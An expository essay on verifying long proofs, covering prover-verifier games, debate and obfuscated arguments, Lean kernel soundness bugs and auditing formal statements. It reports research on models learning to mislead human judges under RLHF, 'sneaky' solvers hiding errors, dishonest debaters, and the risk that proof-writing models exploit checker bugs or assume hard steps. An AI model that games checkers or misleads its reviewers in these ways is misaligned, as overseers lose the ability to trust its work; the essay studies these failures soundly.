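Models sometimes write steps that they would reject if asked to check them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write and check proofs in a very simple logical language. A program found the first real error in each proof. The models often wrote an invalid inference in a proof but correctly judged the same inference invalid when it appeared on its own. Even the strongest models often did this.

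This is encouraging for step-wise checking because it means a model can recognize some of the flaws in its own proofs. Having the model judge its steps separately should catch some of them before a person reads anything. But this comparison doesn't show whether the surrounding proof hides the error, because the models were also writing in one case and judging in the other. The inferences also stated all their premises. A line such as "Hence B" from an ordinary proof doesn't, so it would be much harder to judge alone.

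### Training that makes solutions harder to judge

The miss rate depends both on the reader and on how the text is written, which training can change.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve school arithmetic problems, rewarding it only for right answers. Its solutions became harder to follow. When people had limited time to judge whether a solution was right, they made nearly twice as many mistakes on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained model.

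The researchers then added a weaker model as a checker and trained the solver in two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the checker, and the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. They kept retraining the checker on both kinds of solution. Over time, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The solver's accuracy improved only about half as much as it would have from training on answers alone. The same training setup can therefore produce text that helps a reader find errors or text that hides them, depending on what it rewards.

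In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that models can produce misleading solutions even when nobody asks for them. They trained models on a reward meant to reflect human approval, which is common practice. People had three to ten minutes to judge the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. After the training, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were correct no more often than before. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Some of the wrong programs were harder to read than before, and some passed the simple tests that people tend to try.

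If the same thing happened with the steps of a proof, a miss rate measured before training would understate the miss rate afterwards. In the example with ten flaws in 1,000 steps, a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 50% would leave five flaws undetected instead of three, even though the reader was just as careful. The people in both experiments had only a few minutes. An expert with a week might be much harder to mislead, although an expert checking a long proof would also have few minutes per step.

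Persuasive writing does less harm when someone argues the other side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. An opponent with access to the story can quote the passage that refutes a false claim. Debate may also work for checking arguments that are too long for anyone to read, provided that the opponent can find evidence to quote.

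### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In one form of debate, a model writes out every step of an argument and a second model points to a step it thinks is wrong. A person then judges only that step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the number of human judgements needed to settle such a debate doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The honest model also needs little more computation than solving the problem would take.

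When an argument is too long even for a model to write out, two models can expand only the parts they dispute. One model divides its claim into a few subclaims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach something a person can judge. But the second model may know that the overall claim is false without knowing which subclaim to pick. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem in 2020 while testing debates between people, and they describe it in *Debate update*. They call a long argument for a false claim *obfuscated* if it has a few flawed steps that neither side can locate.

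Their example uses a large number called RSA-2048, but we can start with a smaller one. Suppose somebody claims 8,633 is prime and offers 91 steps as proof: 2 doesn't divide it, 3 doesn't divide it, and so on up to 92. (If a number this size isn't prime, it must have a divisor in that range.) We can tell the claim is false without looking at any of the steps. If 8,633 were prime, then by Fermat's little theorem, 2 raised to the power 8,632 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8,633, but the remainder is 7,020.

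This calculation shows that one of the 91 steps must be wrong, but not which one. Someone who checked ten of them at random would have an 11% chance of finding it. The false step is "89 doesn't divide 8,633", since 89 × 97 = 8,633.

With only 91 steps, we could check them all. The same argument for RSA-2048, which has 617 digits, would take about 10³⁰⁸ steps. Similar calculations show that RSA-2048 isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. In a debate, the dishonest side picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest side knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which, and it faces the same problem each time the dishonest side divides the range again. If it could reliably choose a half that contains a factor, it could find the factors.

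The honest side can offer its own argument, made up of the calculation and a proof that the method works. The dishonest side can then give the same reply, that the proof must contain a mistake it can't locate. A judge who follows either debate to the end will probably find a correct step. The only difference is that the honest argument has no incorrect steps, while the dishonest one has very few.

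Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because proving that a test works is clearly a different kind of task from factoring a huge number. They took the problem seriously because it also came up in debates about physics puzzles, such as those about an iceberg and a ball on a string, where the two kinds of argument looked much more alike. They partly expanded one sound argument into about 30 claims. Among the claims at the ends of its branches, the largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

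They also give a recipe for building an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right, and about 50% likely if it is wrong. They assume the subclaim, use it to support the answer, and repeat. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has many false assumptions to argue from. The debater never needs to know which assumptions are false, so questioning them wouldn't help identify the false ones.

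Checking a random sample of steps is unreliable when a single flaw can invalidate an argument. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it, and would need to check 950 for a 95% chance. But if the conclusion could fail only when at least 100 steps were wrong, checking 30 would reveal a bad one about 96% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough to hold despite a few.

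*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests testing whether the first model can answer the kind of question it is relying on. In the factoring case, the second model could multiply two primes it chose and ask which range contains a factor of the product. If the first model can't answer, its confident claims about RSA-2048 deserve little trust. This resembles planting errors to test a reader, and it works only if somebody can make up similar questions with known answers, which is possible for only some kinds of problem.

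### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the *prover*, divides its claim into subclaims, and the other, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim in turn. At the end, a person judges a claim small enough to check. The prover scores points mainly by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

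Suppose the prover claims that a huge number has no factors and divides the possible factors into ten ranges. The estimator knows that one range contains a factor but not which one, so it gives each range a 90% probability of having no factor. The prover doesn't know either, and will probably choose a range that has no factor. The estimate for that range is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover divides that range into ten again, the error shrinks to about 1 point. Because the errors are so small, the prover gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument, even though nobody has found the flaw.

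A dishonest estimator could use the same trick against a sound argument by giving each of ten true subclaims a probability of 90%. No single estimate is far off, but together they could make the conclusion look very doubtful. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be *stable*. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever the probability of misjudging each subclaim is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion comes out wrong is at most ρ × ε. This must hold for every ε and for every way the errors could be related. If ρ is small, small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

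They give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to bring the share down to half, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. But if a conclusion needs every one of its subclaims, ρ equals the number of subclaims, and the uncertainties can add up in full, as in Adams's bound.

The protocol therefore offers little help with ordinary proofs. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels of division. A proof with 1,024 steps, all of them necessary, can be divided in half ten times. Both halves matter at every level, so ρ is 2 and the protocol needs roughly 2¹⁰, or 1,024, debates. Picking steps at random would do about as well. The protocol saves work only when an argument has some redundancy, like the theorem with two independent lines of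 50 steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. First, an honest prover with a stable argument can expect a positive score against any estimator, provided it can answer all of its own subclaims. Second, for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average score low without using much more computation. Only the first result requires stability. The protocol tends to reject unstable arguments even when they are sound, which is safer than accepting unsound ones.

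Nobody has shown that stability is necessary, or worked out which real problems have stable arguments. The results concern average scores over many questions, so they don't guarantee the right verdict on any one question. They also assume that training finds the strategies that the theorems prove exist, and testing that assumption requires experiments with real models. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so that number has to stay small. The person's final judgement could also be systematically wrong.

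An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found and fixed the error. The acknowledgements also thank Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. In the discussion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that mathematical proofs are likely to depend too precisely on single steps. They suggest having models prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and keeping debate for questions that rest on uncertain evidence.

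All of these methods check what a model has written, but Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that written steps may not reflect the model's internal reasoning. The 2026 experiments by Young and by Jia and Mu support this warning.

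## What formal verification checks and what it leaves to people

If a model writes a proof in Lean, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at its steps, because a small program checks each one against fixed rules. Here is a complete Lean theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```
theorem even_add_even (a b k m : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * k) (hb : b = 2 * m) :
    a + b = 2 * (k + m) := by
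  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines state that if a, b, k and m are natural numbers, with a = 2k and b = 2m, then a + b = 2(k + m). The last line is the proof. The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces a with 2k and b with 2m, then uses the library theorem `Nat.mul_add` to replace 2(k + m) with 2k + 2m. Both sides are now the same.

`rw` is a *tactic*, a program that writes out detailed inferences so that people don't have to. The kernel checks that every rule in the finished derivation has what it requires. For example, the rule for replacing equals with equals needs a proof of an equation, and `ha` supplies one for a = 2k. The kernel also checks that the derivation proves exactly the statement above it. If we change the statement to a + b = 2(k + m + 1), no derivation will match and Lean will report an error. The tactic or language model that produces a derivation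 therefore doesn't have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects bad derivations. The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem's name fits the statement, so Lean would have accepted the same proof under the name `fermats_last_theorem`.

The length of a proof affects a kernel's reliability much less than a human reader's. A reader who misses 30% of flaws can miss one at any step, but the kernel applies the same rules to the ten-millionth step as to the first. A correctly programmed kernel misses no flaws, however long the proof. If the program has a bug, all the misses have the same cause, so doubling the proof's length doesn't double the risk. The risk of random hardware faults, which worried von Neumann, does grow with length, but anyone can rerun the check on another machine. Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares Lean checkers, reports that the official kernel takes about 34 minutes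 of processor time to recheck Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, while the fastest checker takes about one minute.

### Twelve referees and a formal proof

The Kepler conjecture has been through both kinds of checking. Johannes Kepler thought that no arrangement of equal balls could fill more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%, the density of a grocer's stack of oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined about 300 pages of text with extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. After about four years, Fejes Tóth reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct. They couldn't check all of the computer work, and an editor told Hales that they had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005.

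Hales had meanwhile started Flyspeck, a project to write out the whole proof for proof assistants. The team finished in 2014, with more than 500,000 lines of proof scripts.

The referees' 99% was an overall impression that nobody could have calculated from miss rates. A thirteenth referee would probably not have raised it much, because they all faced the same mass of calculations. Flyspeck removed that source of doubt by having kernels check the calculations as well as the text. Both methods led to the conclusion that the theorem is true, but this doesn't confirm that the referees had read a correct proof, because Flyspeck formalized a reorganized version of the argument, and Hales and colleagues published a list of errors in the original along the way.

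Flyspeck's statement also needed a human reader. Kallel and El Louadi, in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe a detail that Scharf noticed in 2017. Hales bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. As he wrote it, the constant c can be different for each packing, but the intended statement has one constant for all packings. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant". This looks harmless for the conjecture, because c/r still shrinks to zero as r grows for any particular packing. But a kernel would not have flagged the difference, so it took a person to notice it and work out whether it mattered.

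### Proofs of millions of lines

Formal proof once took far more work than refereeing, and Flyspeck took a team eleven years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude, working largely on its own, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's theorem in 11 days in August 2026. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, the formal proof has 13 million lines, with 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. A person who spent three minutes on each lemma would need about 13 years of full-time work to read them all once.

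Even running the check was difficult. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes on Xena that his own computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

In October, Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Daniel Gorenstein had declared the classification complete while the quasithin case was still unfinished. Lean would reject a formal proof with that kind of gap unless it contained a placeholder, because the final theorem would depend on a lemma that nobody had proved. Formalization can also be quick for a new result, and formalizing and checking OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took only 17 hours, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*.

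### What formalization found in a published proof

Formalizing a published proof is also a severe test of it, because work stops at every gap until somebody fills it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) formalizes part of MIP\*=RE, a famous result in quantum computing. The result concerns a referee who questions two provers with unlimited computing power, who share quantum entanglement but can't communicate. It implies that the referee can verify that a given computer program will eventually stop, although no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

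The proof relies on a test of whether the provers' answers all come from one polynomial. An error in the analysis of an earlier version of this test had affected four results, including the original proof of MIP\*=RE. Lu and colleagues formalized the replacement, a weaker test with a new analysis of about a hundred pages. AI agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days, under human supervision.

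The project recorded 25 places where the formal and published proofs disagreed. Some were mistakes in the formalization and others in the paper. The main theorem needed corrections to two side conditions, and several error bounds were wrong. In one step, the paper replaces one measurement with another but omits the error term that the cited result adds.

Lu and colleagues fixed these mistakes and later improved the final bound, and Thomas Vidick used their library to complete a formal proof of the whole of MIP\*=RE. A referee could have found the missing error term by looking up the cited result. But the argument carries error bounds through dozens of stages, and nobody seems to have looked up every one, even though the earlier test had failed.

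### When the kernel is wrong

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof because its kernel had a bug. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the bug in a postmortem, and skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reproduces much of it.

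The kernel failed to check one part of certain nested definitions of data types, so an ill-formed expression there could go undetected. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's example to a short proof of False, the statement that is never true. Every statement follows from False, so the same trick could have proved any theorem. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report. The week before, they had fixed another such bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes from Lean (2026).

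An honest author was unlikely to trigger the July bug by accident. An earlier stage of Lean catches the ill-formed expression, so the author had to bypass that stage and send the definition directly to the kernel. This is less reassuring when the author is a model trained to get proofs past Lean. Such a model might learn to exploit a bug when that is easier than proving the theorem.

A second kernel provides some protection. Chris Bailey wrote one called nanoda in another programming language, and it checked the part that the official kernel skipped. But a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the Collatz proof, because the expression hidden in the proof also exploited an unrelated bug in that version. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. According to the notes from Lean (2026), the exploit also worked against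 Comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

The second kernel still made cheating harder, since the proof had to exploit two bugs at once. It helps less if both kernels have the same bug, as happened in September. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, reported three more ways to prove False. The September notes from Lean (2026) record that nanoda caught the exploits of one bug but accepted a bogus proof based on another. The third bug was in the software that runs the kernel, where a counter could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. DeMillo and Lipton had this kind of weakness in mind when they objected that trusting a checked proof means trusting everything underneath the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof of a few lines that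 Lean marked as checked.

Kernels can share errors when their code comes from the same source, just as people can when they learned from the same source. Lean4Lean, a checker by Carneiro, had previously exposed a bug in the official kernel, but it also had the July bug because that part of its code was a translation of the official one.

But a flaw in a kernel is much easier to fix than a referee's habitual oversight. The July exploit is now a permanent test for about three dozen checkers, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*. The current official kernel rejects all 97 invalid proofs on the site. After a kernel is repaired, anyone can use it to recheck old proofs from the beginning. If we learned that a referee had always overlooked sign errors, somebody would have to reread every paper that referee had reviewed. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, plans to make rechecking routine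 with a command that runs every kernel supplied with Lean.

### Axioms and placeholders

A kernel checks that a theorem follows from its assumptions, so we also have to know what those assumptions are. An author who hasn't yet proved a step can type `sorry` in place of the proof, and Lean will accept the step with a warning. An author can also declare a new axiom, which Lean takes as true. Both are useful while the work is in progress, but a theorem that looks finished may depend on one of them through a chain of hundreds of lemmas.

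The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom the proof uses, directly or indirectly, including any use of `sorry`. Ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard axioms. One treats equivalent statements as equal, another allows a choice of element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets mathematicians treat a group of related objects as one. Rute (2025) thinks each additional axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. An added axiom may be a well-known theorem, but somebody still has to confirm that it is one and check its wording.

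A clean audit doesn't mean the work is done. On 29 April, the MIP\*=RE project had only one `sorry` left, yet 114 of its 283 target claims were still incomplete. Agents had sometimes assumed the hard part in a lemma's statement instead of proving it. One lemma was supposed to construct a measurement with certain properties, but its early Lean version assumed that the measurement already existed. Lean rightly accepts "if there is such a measurement, then there is such a measurement", so the lemma passes the audit. In another case, an early Lean draft defined one expression as the other, whereas the paper proves that the two are equal.

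When reviewers had the agents restore the intended statements, the number of `sorry` placeholders rose from one to ten. Anyone judging progress by that count would have thought the project was going backwards. The agents removed the last placeholder on 23 May.

An author may assume a difficult result as long as they say so. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, a 2026 paper whose steps Lean has checked, lists which of its cited results are formalized. It also notes that proofs using other cited comparisons take them as hypotheses.

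### Whether the statement means what it should

Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Someone would probably notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement with a sound kernel. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) gives the example of a library that defines `IsPrime` to mean a prime greater than 3. Someone could then prove that every number satisfying `IsPrime` leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, and readers might think the result covers 2 and 3.

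People can look for such mistakes by testing definitions on familiar examples. Trying to prove that 2 satisfies `IsPrime` would expose the problem, and would also have exposed the early definition under which no primes existed. DeDeo and Duede quote a leader of a project to formalize results on sphere packing as saying that such tests catch most bugs but aren't foolproof.

Sometimes the formal statement isn't the theorem in the paper. Buzzard counts 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. (DeMillo and Lipton counted 162 papers with Lean verification, so the total evidently depends on what counts.) In about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never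 said that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who learned only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think it did.

The classification of finite simple groups is harder to assess, because its statement mentions many complicated groups. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of Lean, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. As of 12 November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the *sporadic* groups, the 26 exceptional groups that fit into no infinite family. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

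A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups would be good evidence against some mistakes in its definitions. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would normally be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and the proof should fail. But a proof wouldn't reveal a definition that was too broad and let extra groups onto the list. In the extreme case, an entry that covered every finite simple group would make the theorem trivial. Nobody suspects an error that crude, but people still have to rule out subtler ones.

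### How much is left to read

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much people would have to read to check the statements in OpenAI's ten results of August 2026. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes, and the separate statement files take up 55.6 kilobytes, about 0.26% as much. However, the statement files introduce 218 definitions of their own, even where Mathlib already had a suitable one or could have been given one. One file includes its own version of a computer to define what it means for a problem to be hard. The review status in the project's records is "agent-reviewed".

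Kallel and El Louadi argue that this shortage of readers will get worse as proofs become easier to produce. Suppose the specialists in a field can spare 200 hours a month and need 20 hours to audit one statement, so they can audit ten results a month. If AI developers release ten a month, the specialists can audit them all, but if easier generation raises the number to 200, they can audit only 5%. Traditional referees also did some of this auditing as they read, since it is hard to follow a proof without understanding what its terms mean.

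They add that software can't take over the audit completely. A machine could check that a formal statement matches an informal one only if it had a formal version of the informal statement. That version would need checking too, so the process has to end with a person's judgement.

This last argument seems right, but it doesn't follow that every new result needs the same amount of judgement. If specialists checked one definition carefully and put it in Mathlib, the next hundred theorems could use it with little extra checking. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions for this reason. AI can also help people decide where to look. For *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), AI audits compared the formal statements with the paper's definitions, hypotheses and conclusions. An AI audit also found the mistakes in the formalized *Annals* statements, which people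 had already reviewed. Specialists will still be scarce for a while, but the work could take them far less than the 20 hours in the example.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the ten results is a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes. Mathematicians can build an algebra from any group, and Connes conjectured that for infinite groups satisfying two conditions, the algebra determines the group. OpenAI's model constructed different groups with the same algebra.

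Within a day, a critique appeared arguing that these groups fail one of the conditions, which requires every element except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates (roughly, counterparts elsewhere in the group). A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and commentators found an apparent mistake in the critique. It seemed to be machine-written, and the institution it came from seemed to exist only as a website. At least two other machine-written counterexamples to the conjecture also appeared, and some people tried to settle the matter by asking language models. On 28 August, four weeks after the release, Kallel and El Louadi considered the dispute unresolved.

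Kallel and El Louadi take no side on the mathematics, but some of what they report counts against the critique. They say that the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, and if the kernel worked correctly, the groups satisfy the condition. Kallel and El Louadi describe the dispute as one about whether certain lemmas apply to the groups, and conclude that an auditor can't settle it by reading the statement alone. But a kernel checks whether a lemma applies, so a critic would have to find a bug in the kernel or a fault in one of the definitions.

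The file for this result has 22 definitions in 223 lines, and any of them could be wrong. For example, the definition of the other condition, property (T), covers only spaces in the same "universe" as the group, which limits their size. This is probably harmless, because groups with property (T) are countable and can be tested with fairly small spaces. But it takes a specialist to know that, and Kallel and El Louadi found no public record that a specialist had read the 223 lines and confirmed what they mean.

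### The formal proof and the written one

When a paper comes with a Lean proof of its main theorem, Lean has checked the theorem but not necessarily the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a proof that wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but the original expression gives 1. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this new proof, but the written proof was still wrong.

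Bastounis and colleagues found two less obvious mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One written lemma bounds m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the one in the paper and uses a different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but they object to treating the code as a check of the paper.

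The Lean proof uses the weaker bound, which is enough for the final theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use the stronger bound in another proof can't rely on Lean's check for it. Referees should therefore not approve written lemmas merely because the main theorem has passed Lean. Flyspeck similarly established Kepler's conjecture without checking the exact argument that the twelve referees had read.

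Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the problem is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. This rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but we can infer little from it about how hard it is to translate a particular paper well enough. In their examples, GPT-6 Astra described each Navier–Stokes mismatch in about three minutes, once they told it which lemma or bound to look at. Confirming the mismatches by hand took much longer.

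### Approving definitions instead of steps

With a formal proof, people still approve one item after another, but the items are definitions and statements instead of steps.

| Result | Size of the Lean code | What people need to read |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | A short statement about whole numbers |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Over 250,000 lines imported by the statement's file | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
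| OpenAI's ten results | 20.6 megabytes of proofs | 55.6 kilobytes of statements, with 218 definitions |

In the earlier example with one reader, the chance that all 1,000 approved steps were sound was only 5%. At the same rates, the chance that all 218 approved definitions are right would be about 52%, and about 94% for the 22 in the Connes file. The real flaw rate for definitions may be higher than the 1% in that example, judging by the *Annals* statements. But people can test definitions on examples, and a mistake that makes a theorem false will usually prevent anyone from proving it.

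Definitions also make it easier to divide the work. Earlier, Carla relied on a result m that Ann had proved, and she had to know that they meant the same thing by it. In Lean, she would cite Ann's theorem directly, and the kernel would reject any use that didn't match its statement. Two people working on the four-colour theorem would share one definition of "map" or have to prove a connection between their two.

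Some authors already work this way. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code. The author chose the questions, reviewed the written proofs, and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. For the MIP\*=RE project, one of the original paper's authors audited the main statements and the corrections. The team then reviewed the underlying definitions, down to the most basic ones in Lean.

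Unlike a referee's approval of a printed paper, these approvals can go out of date. Guu formalized a theorem about the Monster, the largest sporadic group, by combining two libraries that used different versions of Lean and represented one of the main objects differently. Guu first had to move one library to newer versions of its dependencies, then prove that the two representations matched. Lean can confirm that a proof still works after such a change. But if the change affected a definition, somebody has to reread it and decide whether it still has the intended meaning.

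## Checking only the answer

RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a series that the company RSA Security published as a challenge, each made by multiplying two secret primes. Stephen Weis factored it on 19 September 2026 with Claude's help. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives only the number and its two 135-digit factors. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) adds that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors, and that the search took ten days and about 30 processor-years.

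Nobody has to read the software to believe the result. A computer can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second, and part of the check is easy by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and the product of those endings, 449,391, has the same last three digits as RSA-896. If a bug in the software had produced wrong factors, multiplying them would have revealed the error.

The check works even when the finder explains nothing. Earlier that month Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number with the words "divides RSA-260". Anyone could confirm this with one division. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Lu said only that he had used "good old paper and pencil", which was probably a joke. If he had published a thousand lines of reasoning instead of the factor, people might still be disputing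 them.

### A random test for a long calculation

Sometimes a full check takes about as long as the original calculation, but a random check is much faster. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found such a check for the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose somebody claims that the product of two square matrices, A and B, is C. We toss a coin for each column of B to make a list r of 0s and 1s. We multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare that with C times r. If C is the right product, the two always agree.

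For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The claimed product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the 51 should be 50. There are four possible lists.

| r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

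The proof in the University of Washington's *lecture 13* shows that a trial misses a wrong product at most half the time, whatever the product's size. Suppose C has a wrong entry in column j, and we have tossed every coin except the one for column j. Changing that coin from 0 to 1 changes the two sides of the comparison by different amounts in the row with the wrong entry, so the sides can agree in that row for at most one of the two outcomes.

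Course slides from the University of Illinois (2019) give the rule that k trials miss a wrong product with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. For twenty trials, that is less than one in a million. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices by the school method takes a trillion multiplications, whereas twenty trials take about six billion simple operations.

Twenty human readers could not offer the same guarantee, because they might share a blind spot, whereas separate coin tosses are independent. The guarantee holds whether C has one wrong entry or a million, and even if somebody chose the errors to be hard to find. But the tosses have to come after the answer, because someone who knew all twenty lists in advance could construct a large wrong matrix that passes every trial.

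### Checking one output at a time

Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995) developed a general theory of such tests. A *program checker* takes a program and one input. It almost certainly accepts the program's output for that input if the program is right on every input, and almost certainly rejects the output if it is wrong. The checker can run the program on other inputs, but it doesn't look at the program's code.

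A grant summary on Grantome describes checking only the answer as a compromise between proving that a program is always right, which is hard, and trying it on examples, which guarantees nothing. The project planned checkers for linear programming, which finds the best value that satisfies a set of limits. For example, a program might be asked for the largest possible x + y when x + 2y is at most 4 and 2x + y is at most 5, and answer 3. The values x = 2 and y = 1 satisfy both limits, so 3 is possible. Adding the two limits together gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9, so x + y can't be more than 3. This one-line certificate rules out every larger answer, no matter how the program found it.

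To check some other answers, the checker has to question the program. Suppose the program must decide whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. If it says they are, it can list which point matches which. If it says they differ, there may be no obvious certificate. The checker can then choose one of the networks by a coin toss, scramble the names of its points, and ask whether the scrambled network matches the first one. A correct program can always tell when the networks really differ. If they are identical, the scrambled copy doesn't show which network the checker chose, so the program has a 50% chance of giving the expected reply. If the checker repeats the test twenty times with new coin tosses, the chance of getting the expected reply every time by luck is less than one in a million.

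Each of these checks covers a single output, and the program may be wrong about the next one. This matters little when the check is quick enough to run every time.

### Spot-checking a proof

The closest thing to a test like this for proofs is the PCP (*probabilistically checkable proof*) theorem. Computer scientists proved in the early 1990s that an author can rewrite any formal proof in a longer form that a checker can test by reading only a few randomly chosen bits. The checker always accepts a correct proof in this form. If the claim is false, the checker has at least a 1/2 chance of rejecting any text the author supplies. The checker reads the same number of bits for a one-page proof as for a million-page proof, and repeating the test makes the chance of accepting a false claim as small as we like.

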